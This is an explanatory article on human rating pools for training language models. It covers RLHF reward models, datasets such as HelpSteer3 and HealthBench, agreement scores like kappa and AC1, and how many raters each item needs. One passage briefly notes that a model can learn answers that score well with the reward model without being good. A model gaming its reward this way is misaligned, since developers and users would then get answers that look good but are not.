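# Keeping ratings reliable as expert and community feedback pools for AI training grow

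## How human ratings become a training signal

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. This gives them knowledge and fluency, but a model at this stage often continues a question instead of answering it, and fluency is a poor guide to whether an answer about a drug or a contract is good. Developers therefore ask human raters (often called annotators or labellers) to judge a model's outputs, and use the judgements to guide further training and to test the finished model. The raters may be doctors, lawyers, programmers, paid crowd workers or ordinary users.

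The best-known way to train a model on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a "reward model" to them, and then adjust the original model until its answers earn high scores from the reward model. The method relies on most people finding it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

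### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The model drafts two answers. Answer A is a warning that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, with advice to ask a pharmacist about paracetamol. Answer B is longer and friendlier, but it contains the false claim that a normal dose with food will do no harm.

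A physician reads two answers to a question, picks one and marks it as much better. The developer stores the question with the chosen and rejected answers. This record, called a preference label, joins tens of thousands of others in a dataset.

Next comes the reward model. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, a score for how good an answer is. To fit it, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly all of them start from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

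$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's score is one point higher, the chance is 73%. It rises to 88% with a two-point lead and 95% with a three-point lead, but it never reaches 100%, so there is always some chance that a rater prefers B.

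Suppose the reward model initially scores longer answers too highly, giving A 0.4 and B 0.9. The formula then assigns a probability of 38% to the physician's actual choice, A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.97, and training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the loss across the whole dataset. If the scores become 2.1 for A and 0.1 for B, the predicted probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

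The reward model learns whatever separates chosen answers from rejected ones, which may include length as well as the qualities raters are meant to reward, such as attention to drug interactions. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on English-language ratings and tested it on pairs in which one answer was known to be better. It picked the better answer 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but 59.8% of the time when only the worse one was wordy.

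Only differences between scores matter in this formula, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. Adding ten to every score leaves every prediction the same. A high score therefore means that an answer is better than the alternatives, but the answer may still be unsafe. If the physician had compared B with an even worse answer, B would have entered the dataset as the chosen answer.

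The formula also has no term for who did the rating. It assumes that all raters share one underlying ordering and differ from it only by random error, but raters differ in expertise, attention and values. One common fix multiplies the score difference by a number β for each rater. A rater with a large β nearly always follows the underlying scores, while one with a β of zero chooses at random.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and without the penalty the language model can learn to write answers that score well but aren't good. When Wang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with their English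 reward model, its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. The main alternative, direct preference optimisation, uses the same pairwise formula to adjust the language model straight from the labels. It is simpler to run, but it needs the same labels, and faults in them still affect the language model.

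### Three forms of feedback

The physician's choice was a pairwise preference, the usual training data for reward models. Developers often also ask how strong the preference is. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference, an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, chose from six steps between −3 (the first answer is much better) and +3 (the second is), with no zero, and could also declare both answers invalid. Strength is hard to record consistently, though. Ratings from one vendor, Scale AI, were mostly near −2 or +2, while those from a second vendor, Translated, which handled the non-English items, clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause was either how the vendors trained their raters or easier prompts. Other teams discard strength. Lambert describes an early eight-step scale that Anthropic reduced to a choice of A or B before training.

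In a scale rating, the rater judges one answer by itself. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, raters score each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness and clarity, and tick boxes for particular faults such as missing information or an unwarranted refusal. Unlike a preference, ratings can record that both answers are bad. Developers can also turn ratings into preferences by pairing the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one, but they cannot turn preferences into ratings.

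In the third form, the rater marks whether an answer meets a written criterion. For the warfarin question, a criterion might be "warns about the risk of bleeding". HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, works this way. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 such judgements, in each of which a physician assessed one answer in one conversation against one of 34 criteria. Narrow criteria show where an answer failed, but they miss any fault that no criterion covers. Even with written criteria, the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

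### Who rates, and at what price

Credentialed experts cost the most. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, reported on Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to grade AI work. In January 2026 its advertised rates ran from $10 an hour for bilingual speakers to $150 for finance experts, with a claimed average of $86. Mercor's own site puts the average at $90, and its *Economics* pages for prospective AI trainers give a range from $12 to more than $200. These figures warrant some caution because they come from a recruiter.

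If one comparison takes ten minutes, an expert at $86 an hour costs about $14 per judgement. Three judgements on each of 40,000 items would cost about $1.7 million, before the vendor's margin. At $12 an hour, the same work would cost $240,000.

Annotation projects pay experts for specialist knowledge, such as knowledge of warfarin. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. The interviewees saw experts as the gold standard, but seven said that limits such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

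Paid crowd workers are the cheaper option, although few figures on their pay are public. Translated pays at least the local minimum wage, and Scale AI sets rates by project, skill and regional cost of living. A careful crowd worker can judge whether an answer follows the instructions, reads clearly and stays consistent, and can look up simple facts. Wang and colleagues allowed web searches and banned AI tools. They also told every rater to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so their dataset would have excluded the warfarin question.

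Unpaid users and volunteers click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two chatbot answers shown side by side, or vote on Arena, a public site that compares anonymous models. A user knows better than any hired rater whether an answer met their need. But a user who asks whether ibuprofen is safe doesn't already know, so they are not well placed to judge whether the answer is correct.

Developers have to keep buying ratings as a model changes. Preference labels work best when they concern the outputs of the model in training or a close relative, so each new version makes the old labels slightly less useful. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which data arrives in weekly batches for six weeks. More of the early data is wasted while the buyer and vendor settle the instructions. Developers now get much of their feedback from other AI models, which is far cheaper,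 but Lambert says the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### What makes ratings good

Rating quality has three parts. Reliability is the degree to which other raters from the same pool would give an item the same rating. Accuracy is how often ratings match the correct answer, where one exists. Coverage is whether the pool includes people competent in each field the items touch and people who share the range of views found among the model's users.

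Developers mostly track agreement between raters, because they can compute it without knowing the right answers. They can use raw agreement or correct it for chance with a score such as kappa. Harvey and colleagues warn against treating agreement as evidence of more than consistency, since raters can agree while all misunderstanding the task in the same way.

In an invented example, a review panel has decided which answer is better in each of 100 pairs of medical answers, half about hearts and half about skin. The longer answer is better in exactly half of the pairs. Specialists are always right in their own field and guess outside it.

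| Pool | Two raters agree | A rating is right | Fields with a competent rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | None |
| Cardiologists, who rate only the heart pairs | 100% | 100% | Heart |
| Equal numbers of cardiologists and dermatologists, pairs handed out at random | 62.5% | 75% | Both |
| The same specialists, each pair sent to its own field | 100% | 100% | Both |

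The crowd workers are perfectly reliable but no more accurate than a coin flip. The cardiologists are reliable and accurate but complete only half the work. The mixed pool covers everything, but its ratings are mediocre unless each pair goes to the right raters, in which case they are excellent. Accuracy can also exceed reliability when a developer combines ratings. If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, any two of them agree on just 58% of items, but the majority is right on 84%.

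Real data includes a case similar to the first row. The programmers who rated code for Wang and colleagues agreed closely, at least after the team removed outlying ratings and the most disputed items. Yet a reward model trained only on those code ratings picked the correct program in just 54.8% of coding pairs on JudgeBench, a test where each pair has one right and one wrong answer, so guessing would score 50%. The likely reason is that the instructions asked raters to weigh comments and coding style along with correctness. The ratings may still have accurately recorded what working programmers like to read.

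The range of viewpoints is just as easy to overestimate. The project's raters came from 77 countries and regions, but 85% of the raters for its general English items were in the United States, Britain or Canada.

### Pool size and raters per item

A project's headline number is usually the size of its pool, meaning everyone who contributed. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the three-step recipe, relied on about 40 contractors. HelpSteer3-Preference had more than 6,400 raters, but only three to five people judged each item, and Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best. Similarly, 186 physicians did the grading for HealthBench, but two of them graded the typical case.

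The number of independent judgements per item, K, is separate from the size of the rater pool. The number of items multiplied by K equals the number of raters multiplied by the average number of judgements each one gives. HelpSteer3's 40,476 published items work out to roughly 20 to 30 judgements per rater, while the HealthBench physicians averaged about 327. If a developer doubles the pool and changes nothing else, the average rater does half as much work and each item still gets the same number of judgements.

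Projects recruit thousands of raters partly because of volume and deadlines, and partly because expertise is narrow. Liu and colleagues note that one rater may be highly reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. Wang and colleagues recruited accordingly, asking for a relevant degree for science items, software engineering experience for code and fluency for each language. If anyone could judge any item, three raters would be enough to give every item three ratings. If the items span 26 medical specialties and each physician is competent in only one, the minimum is 78. Adding a second language that none of the 78 speaks raises it to 156, not counting replacements for physicians who fall ill or quit.

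It is less clear how finely a developer must divide fields of expertise. Borgohain and Mariathas checked whether HealthBench physicians disagreed less on cases within their own specialty and found no effect. Because the dataset does not identify the raters, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, and they call the test underpowered. The mix of questions may also matter, since family and internal medicine account for 41% of the benchmark's prompts and a cardiologist can probably judge many of those.

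## How agreement between raters is measured

The simplest score is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, it is the average over every pair. Careless raters can still score well on it. If two people ignore the answers and each mark 90% of them "good" at random, they will agree on about 82%.

Most other scores subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce, and they share one form:

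$$\text{score} = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

$A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The score is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. Nobody can observe $A_e$, and Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that it depends on a model of how people would label items if nothing about the items guided them. Each score uses its own model, and the results can differ widely.

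### Kappa and AC1 on the same ratings

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is for two raters who label the same items. Its chance model keeps each rater's overall proportions but deals the labels out at random. If the first rater marks a share $p_1$ of criteria as met and the second marks $p_2$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2001 as an alternative. With two labels, and $p$ as the average of $p_1$ and $p_2$, it is

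$$AC_1 = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = 2p(1-p)$$

Gwet's model assumes that raters guess on only some of the items, and that two guesses match half the time. It estimates the share of guesses as $4p(1-p)$, which is 100% when raters use both labels equally and approaches zero as they use one label for nearly every item.

Suppose two physicians each judge whether an answer meets 100 written criteria, and they agree on 80. The 20 disagreements split evenly, so neither physician is stricter. The table shows two ways this could happen.

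| | Skewed labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both say met | 70 | 40 |
| Both say unmet | 10 | 40 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement under kappa | 68% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| Chance agreement under AC1 | 32% | 50% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

In the skewed case, each physician marks 80 of the 100 criteria as met. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of criteria. They actually agree on 80%, which is 12 of the 32 possible points above chance, so kappa is 12/32 = 0.375. In the balanced case, chance agreement is 50%, so the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of 30/50 = 0.6. AC1 is higher in the skewed case because its estimate of chance agreement falls as the labels become more lopsided. In the scenarios plotted in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect on kappa becomes visible once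 one label covers more than about 60% of items.

In extreme cases, kappa is zero even though raters agree almost perfectly. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although its two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and all 14 for the other. The first zero occurs because one rater gave every model the same label, which makes chance agreement equal observed agreement whatever the other rater does. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, reports a kappa of 0.000 for the same reason. The zero for 14 out of 14 is only a convention, because the formula divides zero by zero when both raters give every item the same label.

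### The dispute over which score to trust

Supporters of AC1 find it absurd that raters who nearly always agree can receive a kappa near zero. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Their kappas ranged from 0.565 to 1, and their AC1 scores from 0.757 to 1. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises Gwet's theoretical objection that kappa computes chance agreement from all the ratings, as if raters had assigned them all at random.

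*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared kappa-like scores on a million two-by-two tables and found that kappa performed poorly and AC1 performed well. But the benchmark was an older score called G, which for two labels equals twice the percent agreement minus one. A score that stays close to percent agreement was bound to do well on this test, so the result can't settle the dispute over whether a score should stay close to it.

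Kraemer and colleagues made the main defence of kappa in a 2002 paper, arguing that it is hard to measure anything reliably in a population where almost everyone is alike. The same 2023 summary contrasts this with Gwet's view. If nearly every answer meets a criterion, the ratings contain little evidence that the physicians could spot one that doesn't. In the skewed example, the physicians gave 160 "met" judgements between them, and 140 of those matched the other physician's (87.5%), but only 20 of their 40 "unmet" judgements matched (50%). In the balanced example, both figures are 80%. The low agreement on unmet criteria should matter to a developer because those are the criteria the model failed.

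AC1 is also flawed because, as Menzner and Leidner note, it can be positive even when raters label independently. The two careless raters from the start of this section, who mark 90% of answers "good" at random, have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. Menzner and Leidner also cite Vach and Gerke, who argue that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is measured rather than repairing the measurement.

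When labels are skewed, agreement on each label separately is more informative than either score. Menzner and Leidner recommend that researchers choose their main score before they see the results, and publish it with percent agreement, the share of each label and at least one alternative score. They also warn that padding a checklist with irrelevant items raises percent agreement. For example, people who disagree over whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck will all agree that it shows none of the other animals listed. A list of criteria that almost any answer meets would have the same effect.

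### Many raters, missing ratings and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa assumes that the same two people rate every item. In a large pool, three people may rate one item and a different three the next. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, allows this. It scores each item by the share of rater pairs that agree. If two of three raters say "met", one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. The average over items is $A_o$. For $A_e$, researchers take the share of all ratings that went to each label, square the shares and add them up. Every item needs the same number of ratings, and the measure ignores any ranking among the labels.

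Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two ratings in the dataset. Researchers choose the distance to suit the scale. For unordered labels, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference. Items can have different numbers of ratings, but those with only one are excluded because there is nothing to compare it with.

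In the skewed example, $D_o$ is 0.20 and $D_e$ is 0.322, so alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these scores, treats the two as equivalent for two raters and unordered labels, but they can differ. Suppose all 20 disagreements go the same way, so that one physician marks 90 criteria as met and the other 70. Cohen's kappa rises from 0.375 to 0.41, even though one physician is now consistently stricter. Alpha stays at 0.378 because it pools everyone's ratings before computing the disagreement expected by chance.

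On an ordered scale, a near miss should count for less than a clash. The usual method gives partial credit with quadratic weights, which *PrivDev* (2026) writes as

$$w_{kl} = 1 - \left(\frac{s_k - s_l}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}\right)^2$$

where $s_k$ and $s_l$ are the two ratings. On a scale from −3 to +3, ratings one point apart get 97% credit and a clash between −3 and +3 gets none. Weighted kappa and AC2, the ordered version of AC1, both use such weights. They suit quality scores better than preferences. Ratings of −1 and +1 get 89% credit, exactly the same as +1 and +3, although the first two raters disagree about which answer is better and the second two don't.

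For numerical scores, many researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Suppose one rater gives four answers the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter rater gives the same answers 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their percent agreement is zero, but the ICC is 0.77. The consistency version of the ICC leaves out the rater term and equals 1, because both raters put the answers in the same order by the same margins. Consistency is enough if the same people score every answer. If different people score different answers, an answer can get a low score because it went to a strict rater, so the developer needs a version that counts differences in strictness as error. Other versions give the reliability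 of an average of several ratings, which is higher than that of a single rating. The same split of variance can show how much of physicians' disagreement comes from who is rating.

The next table draws mainly on James.

| Score | Number of raters | Works with missing ratings | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | No | With weights |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any fixed number per item | No | No |
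| Krippendorff's alpha | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Any | Yes | With weights, as AC2 |
| Intraclass correlation | Any | Yes | Numerical scores |

For a large pool with a varying number of ratings per item, alpha is the natural choice.

### How selection raises agreement

Wang and colleagues calculated a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.89 for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, with values ranging from 0.857 for the multilingual items to 0.897 for code. These figures are very high for preferences between chatbot answers, partly because of how the team processed the ratings.

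The team first dropped any item that a rater had marked as having no valid answer. Each remaining item had three to five ratings, and the team kept the three closest to one another. If those three spanned more than two points, the team dropped the item. The final label is the average of the three, rounded to a whole number.

Suppose five raters give an item −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer, so two raters prefer the first answer and three prefer the second. The closest three ratings are 1, 2 and 2. They span one point, so the item stays, and their average of 1.67 rounds to 2, meaning the second answer is better. The average of all five ratings is 0.4, which would have rounded to 0, a tie.

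| | All five ratings | The three kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of raters who prefer the same answer | 4 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| Average squared gap between two ratings | 6.6 | 0.67 |
| Final label | 0 (tie) | 2 (second answer better) |

The effect on a whole dataset is known for the predecessor, which used nearly the same procedure. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) reported a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw ratings. Keeping only the closest three ratings and removing the 10% of tasks with a wide spread raised it to 0.843. Also removing the items whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878, without any rater changing a judgement.

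Selecting the closest ratings can produce agreement even when raters choose at random. If five people flip coins to choose between answers A and B, at least three will choose the same answer, so a developer who keeps the closest three ratings will find perfect agreement on every item and a kappa of 1. The effect is weaker in HelpSteer3 because of its six-step scale and its limit on spread, and an item with only three ratings has none to discard.

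The 0.89 shows that the ratings behind each final label are close to one another. That is useful for training, since careless ratings add noise and disputed items give the reward model little to learn from. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering, and all three probably helped. But the figure doesn't measure reliability, which is how likely another rater from the same pool would be to agree. The raw ratings are a much better guide to that, and in the earlier dataset they agreed only moderately.

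It also does not establish that the discarded ratings were mistakes. The raters who gave −2 and −1 in the example may have been careless, or they may have been the only two who noticed a factual error in the second answer. The procedure removes their ratings either way. Developers who filter like this should publish agreement before and after filtering, as HelpSteer2-Preference did.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

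Even unfiltered agreement may come from a shared mistake, as with the hypothetical crowd workers who always picked the longer answer. James warns that similar experts can agree closely while amplifying their shared biases. James also warns that tight deadlines push raters towards superficial judgements, which may inflate agreement.

Instructions can also produce agreement directly. The HelpSteer3 guidelines instruct raters who consider two answers tied to slightly prefer the shorter one. Raters who follow this rule will agree on tied pairs, but their agreement isn't evidence that the shorter answer is better. The guidelines also link the strength of a preference to the gap between the two answers' helpfulness scores, so that "much better" requires a gap of at least two points. Rules like these make labels more uniform, which may be useful in a training set, but they don't make the labels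 more correct.

The reverse also happens, and raters who are usually right can agree only moderately. Suppose two raters judge criteria of which half are truly met, each is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A_o = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad \kappa = (2a-1)^2$$

| Each rater is right | They agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 |
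| 85% | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.81 |

Raters who are each right 85% of the time can have a kappa of only 0.49. For kappa to exceed 0.8, raters must either each be right about 95% of the time or make the same mistakes. A developer needs outside evidence, such as items with known answers, to tell whether a high kappa comes from accuracy or shared mistakes.

Some items have no single correct answer. Two users may reasonably disagree about which of two poems is better, and low agreement then reflects a real difference in taste. Rewriting the instructions until everyone agrees would raise the agreement score but lose that information.

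### The trouble with fixed thresholds

In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed labels for kappa: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary, but researchers still use them widely. Users of Krippendorff's alpha often ask for at least 0.80 but accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Wang and colleagues also treat values above 0.8 as a sign of strong reliability.

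The same raters can fall into different agreement bands on different items. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time have a kappa of 0.64 when half the criteria are truly met, which Landis and Koch would call "substantial". When 90% of the criteria are met, their kappa falls to 0.39, which is only "fair". They would pass a fixed threshold between those values on the first set of items and fail it on the second.

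The Landis and Koch bands also don't carry over from one score to another. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that locate events in video, reports 91% agreement between checkers and an AC1 of 0.879, and uses the bands to call this agreement substantial to near-perfect. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply these bands to AC1, because AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable. On the benchmark's surgery videos, the checkers agreed 83% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.782. If each decision was either "acceptable" or "not acceptable", these figures imply a kappa of only about 0.1 to 0.3.

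Small samples also make kappa less precise. In the skewed example with 100 criteria, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.375 runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.62, or from slight to substantial agreement. James recommends always publishing these intervals, and describes a proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace universal cut-offs with benchmarks based on replication, which means repeating the rating with other people and comparing the results. This costs more but tests reliability directly.

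A high overall agreement score can also hide a disagreement that changes the outcome. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), two AI models graded the same 769 answers to clinical questions, one criterion at a time. They agreed on 94% of 8,047 decisions, with a kappa of 0.879 and an AC1 of 0.884, which would pass any of the usual thresholds. But the four AI agents that wrote the answers were too close together to rank under the first grader's scores, while the second grader's scores separated three pairs of them. Much of the disagreement came from a single criterion, a penalty for citing an irrelevant source. Without it, neither grader separated any pair. Agreement scores for each criterion would show developers which wording needs fixing.

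## How many raters each item needs

Raters who agree only moderately can still produce a good label together, because some of their mistakes cancel out. But each extra rater helps less than the one before, and if raters tend to make the same mistakes, adding more soon stops helping.

### Majority votes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote is right. Suppose K raters choose between two labels, each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. If K is odd, the majority is right with probability

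$$P_K = \sum_{j=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{j} p^j (1-p)^{K-j}$$

Three raters who are each right 70% of the time are all right on 34.3% of items (0.7³), and exactly two of them are right on another 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right on 78.4%.

| Each rater is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
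| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Two extra raters change the result only if the current winner leads by a single vote and both of them vote the other way. When a panel grows from $2m-1$ to $2m+1$ raters, its accuracy changes by

$$(2p-1)\binom{2m-1}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^m$$

For raters who are right 70% of the time, going from one rater to three raises the accuracy of the majority vote by 8.4 percentage points, and going from three to five raises it by another 5.3. Going from nine to eleven adds only 2.1.

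If $p$ is below 50%, each extra pair of raters makes the vote less accurate. This can happen on deceptive items. If most crowd workers prefer the friendly answer that wrongly calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin, a larger crowd will choose that answer more consistently.

A second rater helps show which items are doubtful but doesn't improve accuracy. If each rater is right with probability $p$ and a coin flip breaks ties, two raters are right with probability $p^2 + p(1-p)$, which equals $p$. When two raters who are each right 70% of the time agree, their label is correct 84% of the time. HealthBench usually has two physicians per case, which is enough to flag a dispute but not to settle it.

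### Averaged scores

When raters give numerical scores, developers usually average them. Each rating is the item's underlying score, meaning the average that the whole pool would give it, plus an error. If underlying scores have variance $\sigma_T^2$ and errors have variance $\sigma_E^2$, the reliability of a single rating is $\rho_1 = \sigma_T^2/(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2)$. Averaging K independent ratings divides the error variance by K and leaves the rest unchanged:

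$$\rho_K = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2/K} = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910.

| Reliability of one rating | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

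If one rating has a reliability of 0.4, adding two more raters raises reliability by 0.27, but going from ten raters to twenty raises it by only 0.06.

The weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw HelpSteer2-Preference ratings is probably close to the reliability of a single rating. If so, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.74 for the average of three randomly chosen ratings and about 0.83 for the average of five.

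Adding raters doesn't remove a bias that the whole pool shares, such as a preference for long answers, because the bias is part of each item's underlying score.

### Shared mistakes

Both calculations assume that raters make independent errors. In practice, raters follow the same instructions, may have learned from the same textbooks and can believe the same confidently stated falsehood. Users who see one another's votes may also copy those votes.

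Suppose each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two raters' errors have correlation $r$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\,[1+(K-1)r]$$

With independent raters it would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the panel is worth:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}$$

As K grows, this effective number approaches $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.2, no panel is worth more than five independent raters.

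| Correlation between errors | 3 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Spearman–Brown uses the correlation between raters' ratings, which is high when they respond to the same real differences between items. The formula for the effective number looks similar but uses the correlation between their errors. To measure that correlation, developers need gold items, which have known answers. If two raters are each wrong on 20% of gold items and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 4%. If both are wrong on 7.2%, the correlation between their errors is (0.072 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.2.

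Shared mistakes also limit how accurate a majority vote can be. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the items, but only 10% of the time on the rest, which involve a popular misconception. The average rater is right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is right on 74% of items, compared with 78% if raters were right 70% of the time on every item, and even a large panel can't do better than 75%.

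Raters with different backgrounds can help more than extra raters with the same one. If the errors of ten cardiologists correlate at 0.4, the ten are worth 2.2 independent raters. Replacing five of them with equally accurate pharmacists raises that to 3.2 if errors still correlate at 0.4 within each profession but at only 0.1 between them.

### More items or more raters per item

A budget of 3,000 ratings can cover 3,000 items once, 1,000 items three times or 300 items ten times. If a developer only wants to know a model's average score, one rating per item is usually best. With N items, K raters per item and a total budget of B = N × K ratings, the variance of the average is

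$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{NK} = \frac{K\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{B}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ is the variation in the model's quality from item to item, and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the variation between ratings of the same item. The noise term depends only on the total number of ratings, but the item term grows with K because the same number of ratings covers fewer items. Even if $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is four times $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$, using five raters per item instead of one makes the standard error of the average 34% larger.

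This changes if new items are expensive. A clinical case that a physician has to write may cost as much as several ratings. If preparing an item costs as much as $c$ ratings, the best K is

$$K^* = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}}$$

With $c$ = 4 and the same noisy raters, that is four raters per item.

The case for single labels also applies to choosing between two models. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that collecting one label each for as many items as possible is the best way to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers, which are models that sort items into two classes.

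Suppose one classifier is 10 percentage points more accurate than another, and raters are right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of the classifiers. With one rater per item, the expected measured gap is 6 points. Majority labels from three raters are right 90% of the time and raise the expected gap to 7.9 points, an increase of 32%. But for the same number of ratings, they cover only a third as many items, which increases the random error in the gap by about 73%. Single labels therefore compare the classifiers more reliably, unless raters share one classifier's mistakes, in which case their labels favour that classifier.

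*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion with real ratings. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents, covering 15 systems for English to German and 13 for English to Chinese. Three translators judged each system's version of each document. The team then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and counted how often a repeat study put systems in the same order wherever the original had found a significant difference. One rating on each of $n$ documents consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of $n/2$.

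Translators often disagreed on individual documents, but single ratings still worked because the noise in them mostly averaged out over many documents. On a typical English–Chinese document, two translators' rankings of the systems had a correlation of only 0.29 (by Kendall's tau, which compares orderings). Across all the documents they shared, the correlation was 0.85.

Riley and colleagues also recommend giving one rater every system's version of the same document, so that a strict rater lowers all the scores alike. In English-to-German translation, this roughly doubled the stability of the rankings compared with unrestricted assignment.

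The translation study was limited to rankings, experienced professionals and at most two ratings per document. It cites a 2015 study by Graham and colleagues, who found that each item needed at least 15 ratings from crowd workers for the scores to correlate well with the true score. They wanted an accurate score for each translated passage, so errors could not average out across passages.

### Measuring the spread of opinion

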